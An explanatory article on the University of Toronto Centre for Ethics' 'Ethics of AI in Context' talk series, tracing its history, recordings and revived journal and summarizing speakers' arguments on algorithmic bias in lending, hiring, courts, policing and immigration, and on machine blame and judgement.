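# Ethics of AI in Context: the University of Toronto Centre for Ethics' talks on artificial intelligence

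## How the series worked and where its recordings went

Ethics of AI in Context was a series of public talks, panels and conferences on artificial intelligence (AI) that the University of Toronto's interdisciplinary Centre for Ethics ran from September 2017 to June 2022. The speakers included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, doctors, sociologists and literary scholars. The Centre recorded most of the talks and released the recordings as videos, podcast episodes and numbered entries in its online Centre for Ethics Journal (C4eJ).

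Many of the systems the speakers discussed depend on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, if a bank trains such a program on past loan files and uses it to score new applicants, the program will repeat the patterns in those files, fair or unfair.

### A lecture that became a series

Markus Dubber, a law professor who then directed the Centre, came to the subject by chance. At his daughter's choir performance he met Ajay Agrawal, the founder of a Toronto programme for start-ups, many of them in AI. Dubber soon began attending the programme's events, and came away thinking that computer scientists wanted to talk about ethics but often lacked a framework for it. On 11 September 2017 he opened the Centre's autumn programme with a lecture by Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University,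 on formal definitions of blame and intention. About 80 people came, as the University of Toronto reported in *'The conscience of AI'* that October. This was more than double the usual attendance (a year later the university's news service put it at "about double"). Dubber turned the lecture into a series and had to start a waiting list.

He also thought that most rules for AI would be out of date before they took force and would fit real problems badly. He put his hopes in professional ethics, meaning the judgement that people who build and use AI exercise in their daily work, and he saw such a series as a way to train that judgement by having engineers and entrepreneurs hear from other disciplines. A good part of the programme, especially after 2019, nevertheless dealt with law and public regulation.

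By the autumn of 2018 the Centre had added three research fellowships and a graduate course. Sorensen (2018), writing for the university's news service, described Dubber's plan for an AI ethics lab with more fellowships, an annual conference and student placements. The Centre later said its Ethics of AI Lab began in 2017, but Dubber was still describing the lab as a future project a year after Halpern's lecture. The talks evidently started first, and the Lab developed around them.

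### What "in context" meant

The Centre for Ethics explained the phrase through four commitments taken from the preface to the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, a book that grew out of the series. The first was to pursue ethical analysis of AI alongside legal, regulatory, philosophical and policy analysis. The second was to study AI together with related technologies such as machine learning, "Big Data" and robotics. The third was to involve the social sciences, the humanities and the professions as well as computer science. The fourth was to extend criticism to everyone involved in making, selling and using AI, from technical experts and venture capitalists to government officials and the general public.

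The series' commitment to many disciplines shows in the Centre for Ethics' schedule, *Ethics of AI in Context 2021-22*, which covers all five seasons. In 2018–19 alone, the single talks came from computer science, engineering, cognitive science, English, philosophy, medicine, criminology and political science. University researchers gave most of the talks, and people who build and sell AI were discussed more often than they spoke. Among the speakers from companies were Kathryn Hume of the firm integrate.ai in 2018 and Tom Slee of the software company SAP in 2019.

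### The formats

A typical event was a two-hour talk on a Tuesday afternoon. The Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI in Context* page gives an abstract, a time (four to six o'clock), a room (200 Larkin) and a video link for Hume's talk. Most of the series has a similar record.

Dubber organized "flash events" at short notice when a story broke. On 28 September 2018, the researcher Petra Molnar spoke about automated decisions in Canada's immigration system, within days of the release of a report on the subject by the law faculty's human rights programme and the Citizen Lab, another Toronto research group. Two weeks later E.G. Rajan, president of an Indian technology company, presented a crime prediction system, and the Toronto criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat replied to him. The Centre published her response as a separate recording. The archive has few other direct exchanges between a system's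 promoter and a researcher who studies such systems.

A parallel strand, Emerging Scholars, featured researchers earlier in their careers. Sabelo Mhlambi, a researcher at Harvard, spoke in it in February 2020 at an event titled *The Moral Limitations of Rationality and Their Implications for the Ethics of AI*. Ethics of AI in Context also shared events with other Centre programmes. It joined Ethics in the City, the Centre's series on urban life, for a five-speaker panel in January 2018 on Sidewalk Toronto, the "smart city" scheme of Sidewalk Labs, and for another panel in May 2020 that looked back on the scheme. "Author Meets Critics" sessions on new books were also shared events.

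The Lab also held five conferences or workshops, on the planned handbook (March 2019), the future of work (May 2020), transparency in the digital environment (May 2021), Afrofuturism and the law (May 2022) and trust (June 2022). The Centre postponed one on AI in medicine, due in July 2021, and the schedule has no new date.

Graduate students from any faculty could follow much of the series for credit through a year-long Centre for Ethics course, which met on Tuesdays roughly every two weeks with guest speakers. The nine sets of guests the Centre named from one year of the course match the public programme of 2020–21, so the course and the series shared speakers. The Centre counted 18 disciplines represented over the years, including architecture, music and religion.

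### How many talks there are

The Centre for Ethics kept an archive of the talks, arranged by year. One of its 122 entries is a text, the editors' preface to the Handbook.

| Year | Entries | What lies behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | Includes three talks on legal ethics and technology that are not on the series' schedule |
| 2018 | 24 | Five entries come from the Sidewalk Toronto panel |
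| 2019 | 33 | Nine come from the March workshop and six from one book forum; one is the preface |
| 2020 | 27 | Includes talks from the Centre's series on the ethics of COVID |
| 2021 | 15 | Mostly single talks |
| 2022 | 13 | January to June only; two whole conferences have one entry each |

These figures count entries, not events, so a rise or fall in them may not reflect a change in the number of events. The March 2019 workshop has nine entries for its nine speakers, while the June 2022 conference has one entry for its six. Counting the workshop and the book forum once each and leaving out the preface reduces the 2019 total from 33 to 19. The 13 entries for 2022 fall within six months, so the series seems to have stopped while it was still busy.

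The archive also has gaps. It doesn't include Vincent Chiao's March 2018 talk on algorithms in sentencing or Regina Rini's November 2018 talk on deepfakes, both of which the schedule lists without a video link.

### From the workshop to the Handbook

On 1 March 2019 the Lab held "Toward a Handbook of Ethics of AI", a one-day workshop with speakers from law, philosophy, economics, English, engineering, urban planning and industry. The handbook came out in July 2020. Dubber edited it with the neurosurgeon Sunit Das, who had spoken in the first weeks of the series, and the law professor Frank Pasquale. Zulak (2020), in *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'*, described the book as building on the series and covering 44 topics in nearly 900 pages.

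Some of the talks closely match chapters in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. At the workshop, Kiel Brennan-Marquez spoke on "fair notice" in the age of Big Data and Ellen Goodman on smart city ethics, and Explore AI Ethics lists Handbook chapters by both with nearly the same titles. Molnar's flash event corresponds to a chapter on migration management. Students in the graduate course, with research assistants and student affiliates of the Lab, compiled an open-access annotated bibliography to accompany the book. It had more than 800 sources at launch and later passed 900. The Handbook is often a better starting point than the video for a reader who wants a speaker's considered argument with references.

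### Online, and then over

People attended the talks in room 200 until early spring 2020, when the pandemic put an end to in-person events. The schedule lists a talk by Azim Shariff for 31 March 2020 with no recording, and events resumed online in May. Talks were still being held online in February 2022, when the Centre for Ethics' page for Hannah-Moffat's *Algorithmic Adaptability and Ethics Washing* gave the Centre's YouTube channel as the venue. Channel subscribers received a notification when the talk began.

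The last event on the schedule is the conference "Trust and the Ethics of AI", on 20 June 2022. The Centre for Ethics seems never to have announced that the series had ended. By April 2024 its website menu listed the Lab under "Past Projects", together with the Handbook, Ethics in the City and the journal. That same month, however, the site still listed the Lab, the journal and the Centre's podcasts among its current activities. Two years later the Centre had removed all three from its list of current activities.

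Sergio Tenenbaum, a philosopher who works on practical reason, now directs the Centre, according to its staff page. The Centre's work on AI continues mainly through Algorithmic Bias in Canada (ABC), a research partnership. Algorithmic bias here means that an automated system's outputs systematically disadvantage some group of people. Macdonald (2026) reported in *When the algorithm is wrong* that Karina Vold, a Toronto philosopher of AI, founded the project because few people working on the problem had a background in critical race studies or the philosophy of race. Vold leads it with Tenenbaum and the philosopher William Paris, and Miron Clay-Gilmore is its postdoctoral fellow.

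ABC has a narrower theme than the old series and more outside partners. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's version of Macdonald's article, also titled *When the algorithm is wrong*, lists as sponsors the Centre, the institute itself (a Toronto research body on technology and society), a Quebec ethics centre, the First Nations organisation Chiefs of Ontario and the Data & Trust Office of TELUS, a telecommunications company. TELUS also hosts student placements. According to Mitacs, which supports research internships in Canada, the students study the risks of bias and help with the company's annual report on responsible AI.

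In the 2025–26 academic year, the seminars ran at the Centre every second Wednesday from three to five. Benjamin Wald of Chiefs of Ontario spoke in September 2025 on *First Nations Data Sovereignty and AI*. Ishtiaque Ahmed, who had spoken in the old series in January 2021, gave *Ethics in Translation* in November, and the legal scholar Gideon Christian spoke in February 2026 on racism in facial recognition. Recording has become less consistent. The Centre for Ethics' *Past events* page lists seven sessions in that Wednesday slot between November 2025 and March 2026, and three of them link to a recording.

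It is unclear whether there is an autumn 2026 season. In June 2026 the Centre for Ethics was taking applications for ABC fellowships and internships for 2026–27, so the project continues, but neither its site nor the university's other event pages list a seminar dated after the summer.

### One talk through every channel

Chelsea Barabas, then at the MIT Media Lab, spoke in the series on 26 February 2019 about "ethical AI" in criminal law. The schedule gives the date and links to the video. On 1 March the Centre posted the talk in its journal under the full title, with a citation number: Barabas (2019), *Beyond Accuracy and Bias*, [2019 C4eJ 9]. The number identifies the talk as the ninth piece in the 2019 volume and let people cite the video like an article. The talk was also released as audio and is one of the samples on the Centre's *C4ePodcasts* page, which directs listeners to SoundCloud,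 Apple's iTunes, Spotify and an RSS feed, the file that podcast apps read to find episodes. Barabas also wrote a Handbook chapter with a similar title.

Apple lists the podcast as *Ethics of AI in Context*, by the Ethics of AI Lab. A podcast directory lists 61 of the lab's episodes, the last of which, on the trust conference, was released on 8 July 2022. That is about half the number of recordings in the Centre's archive, so a talk missing from the podcast may still have been recorded. Episodes can also be released months after the talks. Alex Hanna, then at Google, spoke in September 2020, and the episode came out in June 2021.

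### The journal under new management

The journal has changed most. In February 2026 its website still had the full Barabas entry. On 17 April an unsigned editorial, C4eJ's *On reviving a journal* (2026), announced that the journal was resuming "under the present masthead". "The Editors", as they call themselves, promised to publish slowly, keep the citation format and print nothing written by a machine.

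In C4eJ's present *Archive*, Barabas's number, [2019 C4eJ 9], is one of 17 among the 47 for 2019 that have no title or speaker beside them. Three of the nine workshop speakers (Slee, Anton Korinek and Jason Millar) have no titled entry. Some of the surviving titles are garbled. A talk by Kristen Thomasen, Suzie Dunn and Kate Robertson now has Thomasen as its only author and the other two names at the front of its title, apparently because software cut the old headline at its first comma. Two pieces share the number [2022 C4eJ 10].

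An entry's citation number can also differ from the year it is listed under. Yukiko Kobayashi Lui's essay on family abolition is the second-oldest of four pieces under the heading 2024, so by the journal's rule it should be [2024 C4eJ 2]. The archive lists it as [2023 C4eJ 21], and no entry now has the number [2024 C4eJ 2]. Searching by author is therefore a more reliable way to follow up a citation from that year. The 2019 talks do seem to have kept their old numbers, since Barabas's number and those of the pieces on either side are the same before and after the revival.

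In their April editorial, the new editors promise to restore "the text as it stood" for older work where possible. In C4eJ's *About the journal*, however, they say that they keep older pieces as metadata (titles, names and numbers) with links to the Internet Archive, and host the full text only with the authors' permission. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so those links lead to the old site as it once looked.

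The editors are harder to identify. The publisher listed in C4eJ's *Legal notice* is "C4eJ — Ethics in Context", with an address on Highway 25 in Halton Hills, a town outside Toronto. The Centre's address, on its *Contact and location* page, is at Trinity College on the university's downtown campus. The new editors write that the journal "began its life" at a university centre and is now under "new editorial stewardship", but they mention no current tie to that centre. The Centre no longer lists the journal among its activities. Neither the editors nor the Centre has said publicly whether the Centre agreed to the revival or has any part in it.

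The second new piece, *The Ethics of a Provincial Gambling Monopoly Going Digital* (July 2026), gives reason for caution. It refers readers to a listing of licensed gambling sites. Its citation line credits Martin O'Neill, yet the text discusses "Martin O'Neill's essay" on solidarity, which the journal had published earlier, as though someone else had written it. The attribution, at least, needs checking. The piece led the journal's home page in November 2026.

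The Centre's YouTube channel is the safest source for recordings of the talks, because the Centre still runs it and directs people there for new ones. The podcast is a good second choice for audio, though it is limited to 61 episodes. The Centre's schedule and event pages are the best source for dates, titles and abstracts. A C4eJ number can still identify a talk given before 2023, but looking it up requires a Wayback Machine copy of the old journal from February 2026 or earlier.

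## Bias and law: automated decisions about people

The speakers who dealt with bias mostly agreed that automated decisions can be unfair. Some treated algorithmic bias as a defect that engineers can measure and repair. Others took it as a sign that an institution was using the system for the wrong purpose, so repairing it would not stop the harm.

### Fair to each group, unfair to the people in it

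Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, spoke in the series on 15 January 2019. In his abstract, on the Centre for Ethics' page for *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), he accepted calls for stronger laws as legitimate but focused on how researchers could also help by designing algorithms that behave better. His published work on fairness is an example of this approach.

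Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and accepts all the blue men and all the green women.

| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Green | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender that turns down every blue woman and every green man can pass an audit that compares men with women and blue people with green people separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the same example with race and gender. They named the pattern "fairness gerrymandering" after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can also arise by accident. When they ran standard machine learning methods on real data, the methods produced similar violations.

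Their remedy is to check a very large family of subgroups. For each one, the auditor multiplies the subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The system passes if no product exceeds a limit chosen beforehand. Blue women are a quarter of the applicants and their gap is 0.5, so their product is 0.125, which exceeds any strict limit. But weighting by size gives small groups less protection. If the limit is 0.01, a lender with the same overall rate could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants and still pass, because the product is only 0.005.

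The auditor can't check every conceivable subgroup, since any imperfect system is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can pick out from protected attributes such as race and sex. The number of combinations still grows quickly, reaching 262,144 with 18 yes-or-no attributes. They proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a known problem in learning theory that is not expected to have an always-fast solution. But ordinary learning methods often handle that problem in practice, so they can be used for auditing too.

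They then turned training into a game between two programs. A "Learner" proposes a decision rule, an "Auditor" looks for the subgroup that the rule treats worst, and the Learner adjusts the rule. On a dataset about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes, the method roughly equalized false positive rates (how often the system wrongly gives a positive label) across the subgroups, and its predictions were still of some use. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common fixes satisfied the fairness test for each broad group, but people in particular combinations of groups still fared much worse.

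Someone still has to decide which attributes count, which rate to equalize and what the system should predict. Zack Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed the choice of what to predict in his January 2020 talk, *Fairness, Interpretability and the Dangers of Solutionism*. In the abstract, he warned that the outcome a program learns to predict is often a weak substitute for what people want. For example, a bank wants good borrowers, but its files record only how the people it accepted repaid.

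Kathryn Hume had presented a business version of the repair view at the Centre in March 2018. In her abstract, *Ethical Algorithms* (Centre for Ethics, 2018), she proposed that companies look for bias at every stage of a product's life and weigh accuracy against explainability. A lender that uses five published rules can tell a rejected applicant which one she failed. A model that combines hundreds of inputs may predict defaults better, but the applicant has much less to contest. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on what she stands to lose and whether she has a right to reasons for the decision.

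### Hiring software

A program can still use race after it is deleted from the data, because other information can stand in for it. Such information is called a proxy, and a home address is a common proxy for race. Karina Vold of the ABC project gave the Schwartz Reisman Institute an example from her own background. For years Mexican Americans couldn't rent or buy homes in many neighbourhoods of Los Angeles, so they cluster in certain zip codes, and a program given zip codes can predict ethnicity.

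Ifeoma Ajunwa, a scholar of employment law then at Cornell University, spoke about hiring in September 2019. In the abstract on emlyon's page for *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2019), she argued that automation has in some cases copied and amplified human prejudice, despite the common belief that taking people out of a decision removes it. This happens because people supplied the examples, chose the criteria and defined success. Software trained on the choices of managers who favoured people like themselves will apply that preference to every applicant it screens, which conflicts with equal opportunity in employment.

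Unlike Kearns, she rejected the framing of algorithmic bias as a technical problem in McGill University's version of the abstract for *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*. She put much of the blame on American law, which defers to employers and lets them hire on criteria as vague as "cultural fit". Even if an engineer equalizes the scores for cultural fit, only the law can make the employer show that it is relevant to the job.

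A defender of the software can answer that the alternative is a human recruiter, who may be worse. *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, an article on automated decisions and human rights, argues more generally that critics should bring evidence and compare machine failures with human ones. Software is also easier to test, because an auditor can submit the same application repeatedly with only the name changed. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban hiring software, but a weaker one to Ajunwa, who claimed only that automation amplifies bias "in some instances" and proposed a legal remedy. Testability also helps little unless someone can make the employer or the vendor submit to the test.

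### Risk scores in court

Chelsea Barabas went further in a February 2019 talk on risk assessment tools, which guide judges and other officials by scoring how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. In 2016 ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, was racially biased. Defenders of such tools answered that the proper test for bias was whether a given score meant the same thing whatever a person's race.

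Both sides can be right about the same tool. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low risk. It labels 50 of 100 people in group A high risk, and 25 of 100 in group B. In group A, 60 people never reoffend, and 20 of them (33%) are labelled high risk. In group B, 70 people never reoffend, and 10 of them (14%) are labelled high risk. The label means the same thing in each group, but someone who never reoffends is more than twice as likely to get it in group A. In general, no tool can satisfy both standards unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

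Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, thought that this whole dispute missed the main question, which is what the tool is for. Their argument has five steps:

1. The usual statistical methods pick out whatever goes along with reoffending, such as age or a criminal record, without explaining why.
2. Punishment can itself cause crime. Prison weakens family ties and job prospects, and research they cite found that high bail, which often keeps people in jail before trial, increased later reoffending.
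3. A score that leads to detention can therefore help to bring about the offence it predicted, and the new record raises the person's next score.
4. Making the score more accurate, or equally accurate for every race, leaves this loop in place.
5. Courts should instead use data to learn what would lower a person's risk, which requires methods that can tell causes from mere correlations.

If two defendants are both likely to miss their court dates, a risk score gives a judge the same reason to detain each of them. A study of the causes might show that one needs a reminder and the other needs a ride to court.

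The obvious objection is that a judge deciding whether to release someone is making a forecast with or without software. If the software forecasts better, the court could jail fewer people with no increase in crime. Barabas and colleagues answer that releasing or detaining someone is already an intervention, and they have a point. If detention raises later reoffending, the judge needs to know the likely result of either decision. But this is a reason to predict the results of both, and it does not yet justify giving up prediction.

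Barabas's later position is harder to defend on this evidence alone. In the abstract of *Beyond Bias*, the article closest to her talk, Barabas (2020) called for an "abolitionist understanding" of prisons and punishment. Someone could accept all five steps and still think that courts should sometimes imprison people. Abolition needs a separate argument about punishment, which research on scoring tools can't supply.

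Hume's trade-off hardly arises in these courts. Most of the tools use fairly simple statistics, but defendants usually see only their final score and have no right to the calculation. Ontario is still working out its rules. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Paper 3 AI and Risk Assessment* (2025) sought comments on the use of such tools. Its *Paper 5 Systemic Oversight* (2025) criticized Bill 194, the province's law on AI in the public sector, for leaving it unclear how far future regulations could cover police and courts.

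### A crime prediction system meets a criminologist

In October 2018, E.G. Rajan presented a crime prediction system that was still in development. According to the Centre for Ethics' announcement, *Crime Prediction Support System (CPSS)* (2018), it would learn from "genuine" crime databases, starting with American and Indian ones, without damaging "the dignity of any ethnic society". The intended customers included security agencies, private individuals, the media and "real estate businessmen". Rajan also planned to train intelligence agencies in predictive policing.

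The announcement contains no test results and does not explain how anyone would check the promise about dignity. Genuine data do not settle the matter, because crime databases record what police and victims report. If officers patrol one district twice as often as another with the same amount of drug use, they will record more drug offences there, and the program will send them back. Sales to the property trade would add another harm, since a forecast of crime could lower the value of people's homes.

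Kelly Hannah-Moffat's recorded reply has no published text. The closest written guide to her views at the time is the abstract of a talk she gave three months later, *Risk, Intersectional Inequalities and Racial Proxies* (Centre for Ethics, 2019). In it, she argued that big data was producing a new kind of "algorithmic risk", different from the older statistical scores, and bringing technologists into criminal justice as a new class of expert. She left open whether such systems could learn to limit bias and inequality.

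The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* describes how police in Oakland, California, dropped PredPol, a program that forecast where crimes would happen, after an internal committee found no credible evidence that it reduced crime. The committee also worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods. In Canada, The Logic's *Research group calls for pause on emerging use of algorithmic policing* reported that police in Calgary used data software from the American firm Palantir but left its forecasting functions switched off, while Saskatchewan built its own system. The Oakland committee's doubt about effectiveness is more basic than its worry about minority neighbourhoods, because a forecast that doesn't reduce crime has no benefit to weigh against the risk of bias.

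### Immigration decisions

Petra Molnar's flash event presented *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018), a report she had written with Lex Gill. They examined public statements, records, policies and drafts from Canada's immigration department and its Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal government, and compared Canada with Australia and Britain. They had also filed 27 requests for government records and were still waiting for answers.

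Gill and Molnar found that Canada had been experimenting with automated immigration decisions since at least 2014 and seemed to be planning more. The software might help to judge whether an application was complete, whether a marriage was genuine or whether a person was a "risk". They concluded that such uses threatened to violate human rights law. According to openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament later read out their warning that an error in a refugee's case could expose that person to torture or death. Their argument was about what could go wrong, as they had no access to the systems and measured no error rates.

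Their seven recommendations included a public list of every system, a freeze on new ones, a binding government-wide standard, an independent oversight body and open source code. They also asked for a public method of deciding which tasks suited automation, and for a federal task force. According to an update by Tsui, also titled *Bots at the Gate*, the report's sponsors presented it to officials in Ottawa.

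Canada now has a binding standard, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It requires departments to assess a system's impact, and Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says it has published more of these assessments than any other department. The Treasury Board was already drafting rules when Gill and Molnar wrote their report, so the directive can't be credited entirely to their work.

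The department did not freeze its use of automated tools. In 2018 it began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India with models built on past decisions, and in January 2022 it extended this to every country. Tools for sponsored spouses and partners followed in 2021 and 2024. IRCC's first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that more than 7 million applications have been assessed in this way. The main oversight body is a committee of senior executives, and the department keeps the tools' rules secret to prevent fraud, as it explains in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

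The department's main safeguard is that no tool may refuse an application or recommend refusal. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the tools can approve a straightforward applicant's eligibility, while officers make every refusal. This removes the worst case that Gill and Molnar feared, a machine that rejects a refugee by itself, but it doesn't remove bias. If a tool quickly approves people who resemble those officers approved in the past, everyone else waits longer and faces closer scrutiny.

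Nobody outside the department can tell how often this happens. Canada collects no data on race in these systems, which rules out a proper audit, according to KM4S, a Canadian site that summarizes research, citing the Churchill Fellowship's *Automated Recommendation Making Tools in Immigration Systems* (2024). The department's lawyers and policy experts can check whether a rule looks like a proxy, but they can't count who gained and who lost by race. The department does know applicants' nationalities, which would allow a rougher check. An auditor using Kearns's method would face the same problem, because the method compares subgroups and the auditor has to know who belongs to each one.

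### Can prediction freeze the law?

Abdi Aidid, a Toronto law professor, raised a different problem in October 2021. He had worked on legal prediction at the company Blue J, where he led the development of research tools. Such software analyzes past judgments to estimate how a court will rule on new facts. In his abstract for the Centre for Ethics, *Legal Prediction and Calcification Risk* (2021), Aidid asked whether lawyers and judges who rely on these estimates will depart from precedent less and less, even when justice requires it. He called this the "calcification problem" and thought it most serious where social values change faster than courts produce new rulings.

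Better accuracy would not solve this problem. Suppose ten clients each want to challenge an outdated rule, and the software correctly gives each a 10% chance of winning. If all ten go to court and the cases are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one wins and changes the law, but there is no chance of that if they all sensibly settle. The next version of the software will then learn from a record in which nobody overturned the rule.

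Lawyers gave such advice long before there was software, and courts have always relied on precedent, so how much software adds to the effect is an open question. Aidid presented it as a risk and proposed ways to reduce it. His book with Benjamin Alarie, *The Legal Singularity* (2023), made an optimistic case for legal prediction. Alarie later discussed two other dangers: prediction could deepen inequality, and it could use legal data out of context. In the abstract for the University of Guelph's *Towards Ethical and Equitable Legal Prediction* (2023), he argued against leaving fairness to adjustments after an algorithm is finished. Precautions against these dangers would not help the ten clients, whose problem is that each follows good advice, but public funding for test cases might.

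### From bias to racism and control

The 2026 ABC seminars returned to the dispute, with a focus on race. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, spoke about facial recognition, which compares a face in one image with faces in others. In the abstract for his talk, he defined "algorithmic racism" as the embedding of racial hierarchy in systems that look neutral. He traced it to biased data, design choices, institutional incentives and secretive use. His evidence included wrongful arrests in the United States and court cases in Canada in which the government had tried to take away people's refugee status.

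Christian compared the result to Jim Crow, the laws and customs that enforced racial segregation in the American South. His claim is stronger than Ajunwa's because it places the software in a long history of racial control. He still relied on a measurable defect, which is that the software misidentifies Black people, and especially Black women, more often. He also called for regulation.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's article on ABC puts the failure rate for Black women "as high as 35 per cent" without citing a source. The figure closely matches a well-known result from 2018. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that one company's software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 34.7% of the time. But guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognizing who she is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology produced more relevant evidence in 2019,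 when it tested face matching. Many programs made far more false matches for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones, though some of the most accurate showed little difference.

Those results are now out of date too, and neither gives an error rate for the systems police use in 2026, so the 35% figure should not be treated as one. A single percentage would be of little use anyway, because the risk to innocent people depends on how many photographs are searched. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, a search through a million photographs will turn up about ten innocent people.

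The arrests show that the harm is real, whatever the rate. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in custody for another person's crime, and police accused Porcha Woodruff of robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Both are Black. Officers acted on a wrong match from the software, so a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone would help even if the software never improved.

Miron Clay-Gilmore gave a talk at the Centre on 10 February 2026, which IHPST listed as *The Technologization of Counterinsurgency*. Counterinsurgency is the military practice of defeating a rebellion by watching and controlling the population around it. In his abstract, from the Centre for Ethics, Clay-Gilmore argued that predictive policing and biometric surveillance have brought this practice home. His concern was "not simply" that the systems reproduce racial bias, but that they are tools of "militarized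 population control". His objection would therefore stand even if the software made no errors, or erred equally often for every group.

Susser's work on predictive policing independently supports part of this history. Susser writes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led American officials to see local police as part of a domestic war on terror and to favour prediction over response. But prediction also has civilian roots. Courts were assessing offenders' risk in the 1920s, and in *Actuarialism and Racial Capitalism*, a 2020 talk in the Centre for Ethics' old series, Rodrigo Ochigame traced the scoring of individuals to insurers, credit bureaus and police departments of the late nineteenth century.

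Even if a system had a military origin, how officials use its predictions would be better evidence of its purpose today. If a high score leads to patrols, stops and surveillance, and almost never to a job or a place in treatment, Clay-Gilmore's description fits. If it mostly leads to help, the system is closer to what Barabas and her colleagues proposed in 2017.

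## Responsibility, judgement and the moral standing of machines

The disputes about bias concerned harm that people caused other people through the systems they built. Other speakers asked whether a machine itself can be to blame, whether it can judge, and whether anyone can wrong it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone can wrong a newborn baby, for example, but it makes no sense to blame the baby for anything.

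### Putting a number on blame

Joe Halpern's opening talk, *Moral Responsibility, Blameworthiness, and Intention* (2017), was a search for definitions exact enough for a computer to use. The paper that grew from this work, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, is Halpern (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. It divides responsibility into causation, blameworthiness and intention. Blameworthiness depends on what the agent could have expected beforehand. The agent's action is compared with another one that was available:

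blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much the other action would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome. The extra cost is how much more effort, danger or distress that action would have involved for the agent, and it counts as zero if that action would have involved less. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost excuses the agent.

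Suppose a monitoring robot in a nursing home detects that a resident is choking and sends no alarm. The resident's chance of dying is 0.9, and an alarm would have cut it to 0.1, so δ is 0.8. If the alarm has an extra cost of 2 and N is 10, the robot's blameworthiness is 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64. With N at 100, it rises to 0.784. If the robot had several alternatives, its blameworthiness is the highest score among them.

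The cost term explains why we don't much blame Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The choice of probabilities matters just as much. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning that came with a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had. It is harder to say what a robot should have "known", and the question soon becomes one about the people who chose its sensors and training data.

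Under this definition, a group can score close to 1 while each member scores near zero. If many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses, for example, any one fisherman's restraint would have changed almost nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this "somewhat disconcerting" and left open how to share out the group's blame. The definition also lowers the score of a company that releases a dangerous product because a rival would otherwise have done so. If the rival was certain to release it, the company scores zero, even if it wanted the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that a poisoner also scores zero if another man was certain to persuade him to shoot the victim instead. They then consider a more realistic case, in which the army would install a voter's candidate if he lost, and call it unreasonable to treat the army's success as certain.

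Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action not affected it. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The person who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, in the paper's sense, but doesn't intend it, since she would have pulled the lever even if the side track had been empty. They did not combine the two measures into one verdict, because they thought it unclear how people do so. They also conceded that nobody has a complete set of probabilities and values, and that people will disagree about which ones a reasonable person would have.

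A more basic gap is that the formula gives the same 0.64 to the robot and to a night nurse who stayed silent. The nurse can explain herself, feel guilty and lose her job. The formula doesn't determine whether the robot is a fit target for blame at all. Many philosophers would say it isn't, because it isn't conscious, but Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that this conclusion is too hasty. On her account, moral agency requires action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, none of which requires consciousness. If she is right, a machine that feels nothing could still be responsible for what it does, but it would have to understand what it was doing. Such understanding was the point at issue in another of the first autumn's talks.

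### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Toronto, gave the talk *Reckoning and Judgment* in October 2017 and set out its argument at length in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He uses "reckoning" to mean the calculation and pattern-matching that computers excel at, and "judgement" to mean deliberate thought that is committed to getting the world right and fits the situation at hand.

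Smith thought the AI of his day had no judgement, because it worked on representations without grasping that they were about something. A route planner will send a driver over a washed-out bridge as long as its map still shows the bridge. A driver who sees the river stops trusting the map, because she knows it is supposed to match the world and she cares whether she drowns. Smith drew here on the philosopher John Haugeland, who had complained that computers "don't give a damn". More data would improve the planner's map, but the planner still would not care whether the map was true. Smith thought neither hand-written rules nor machine learning was leading to judgement, though he did not claim that no machine could ever have it.

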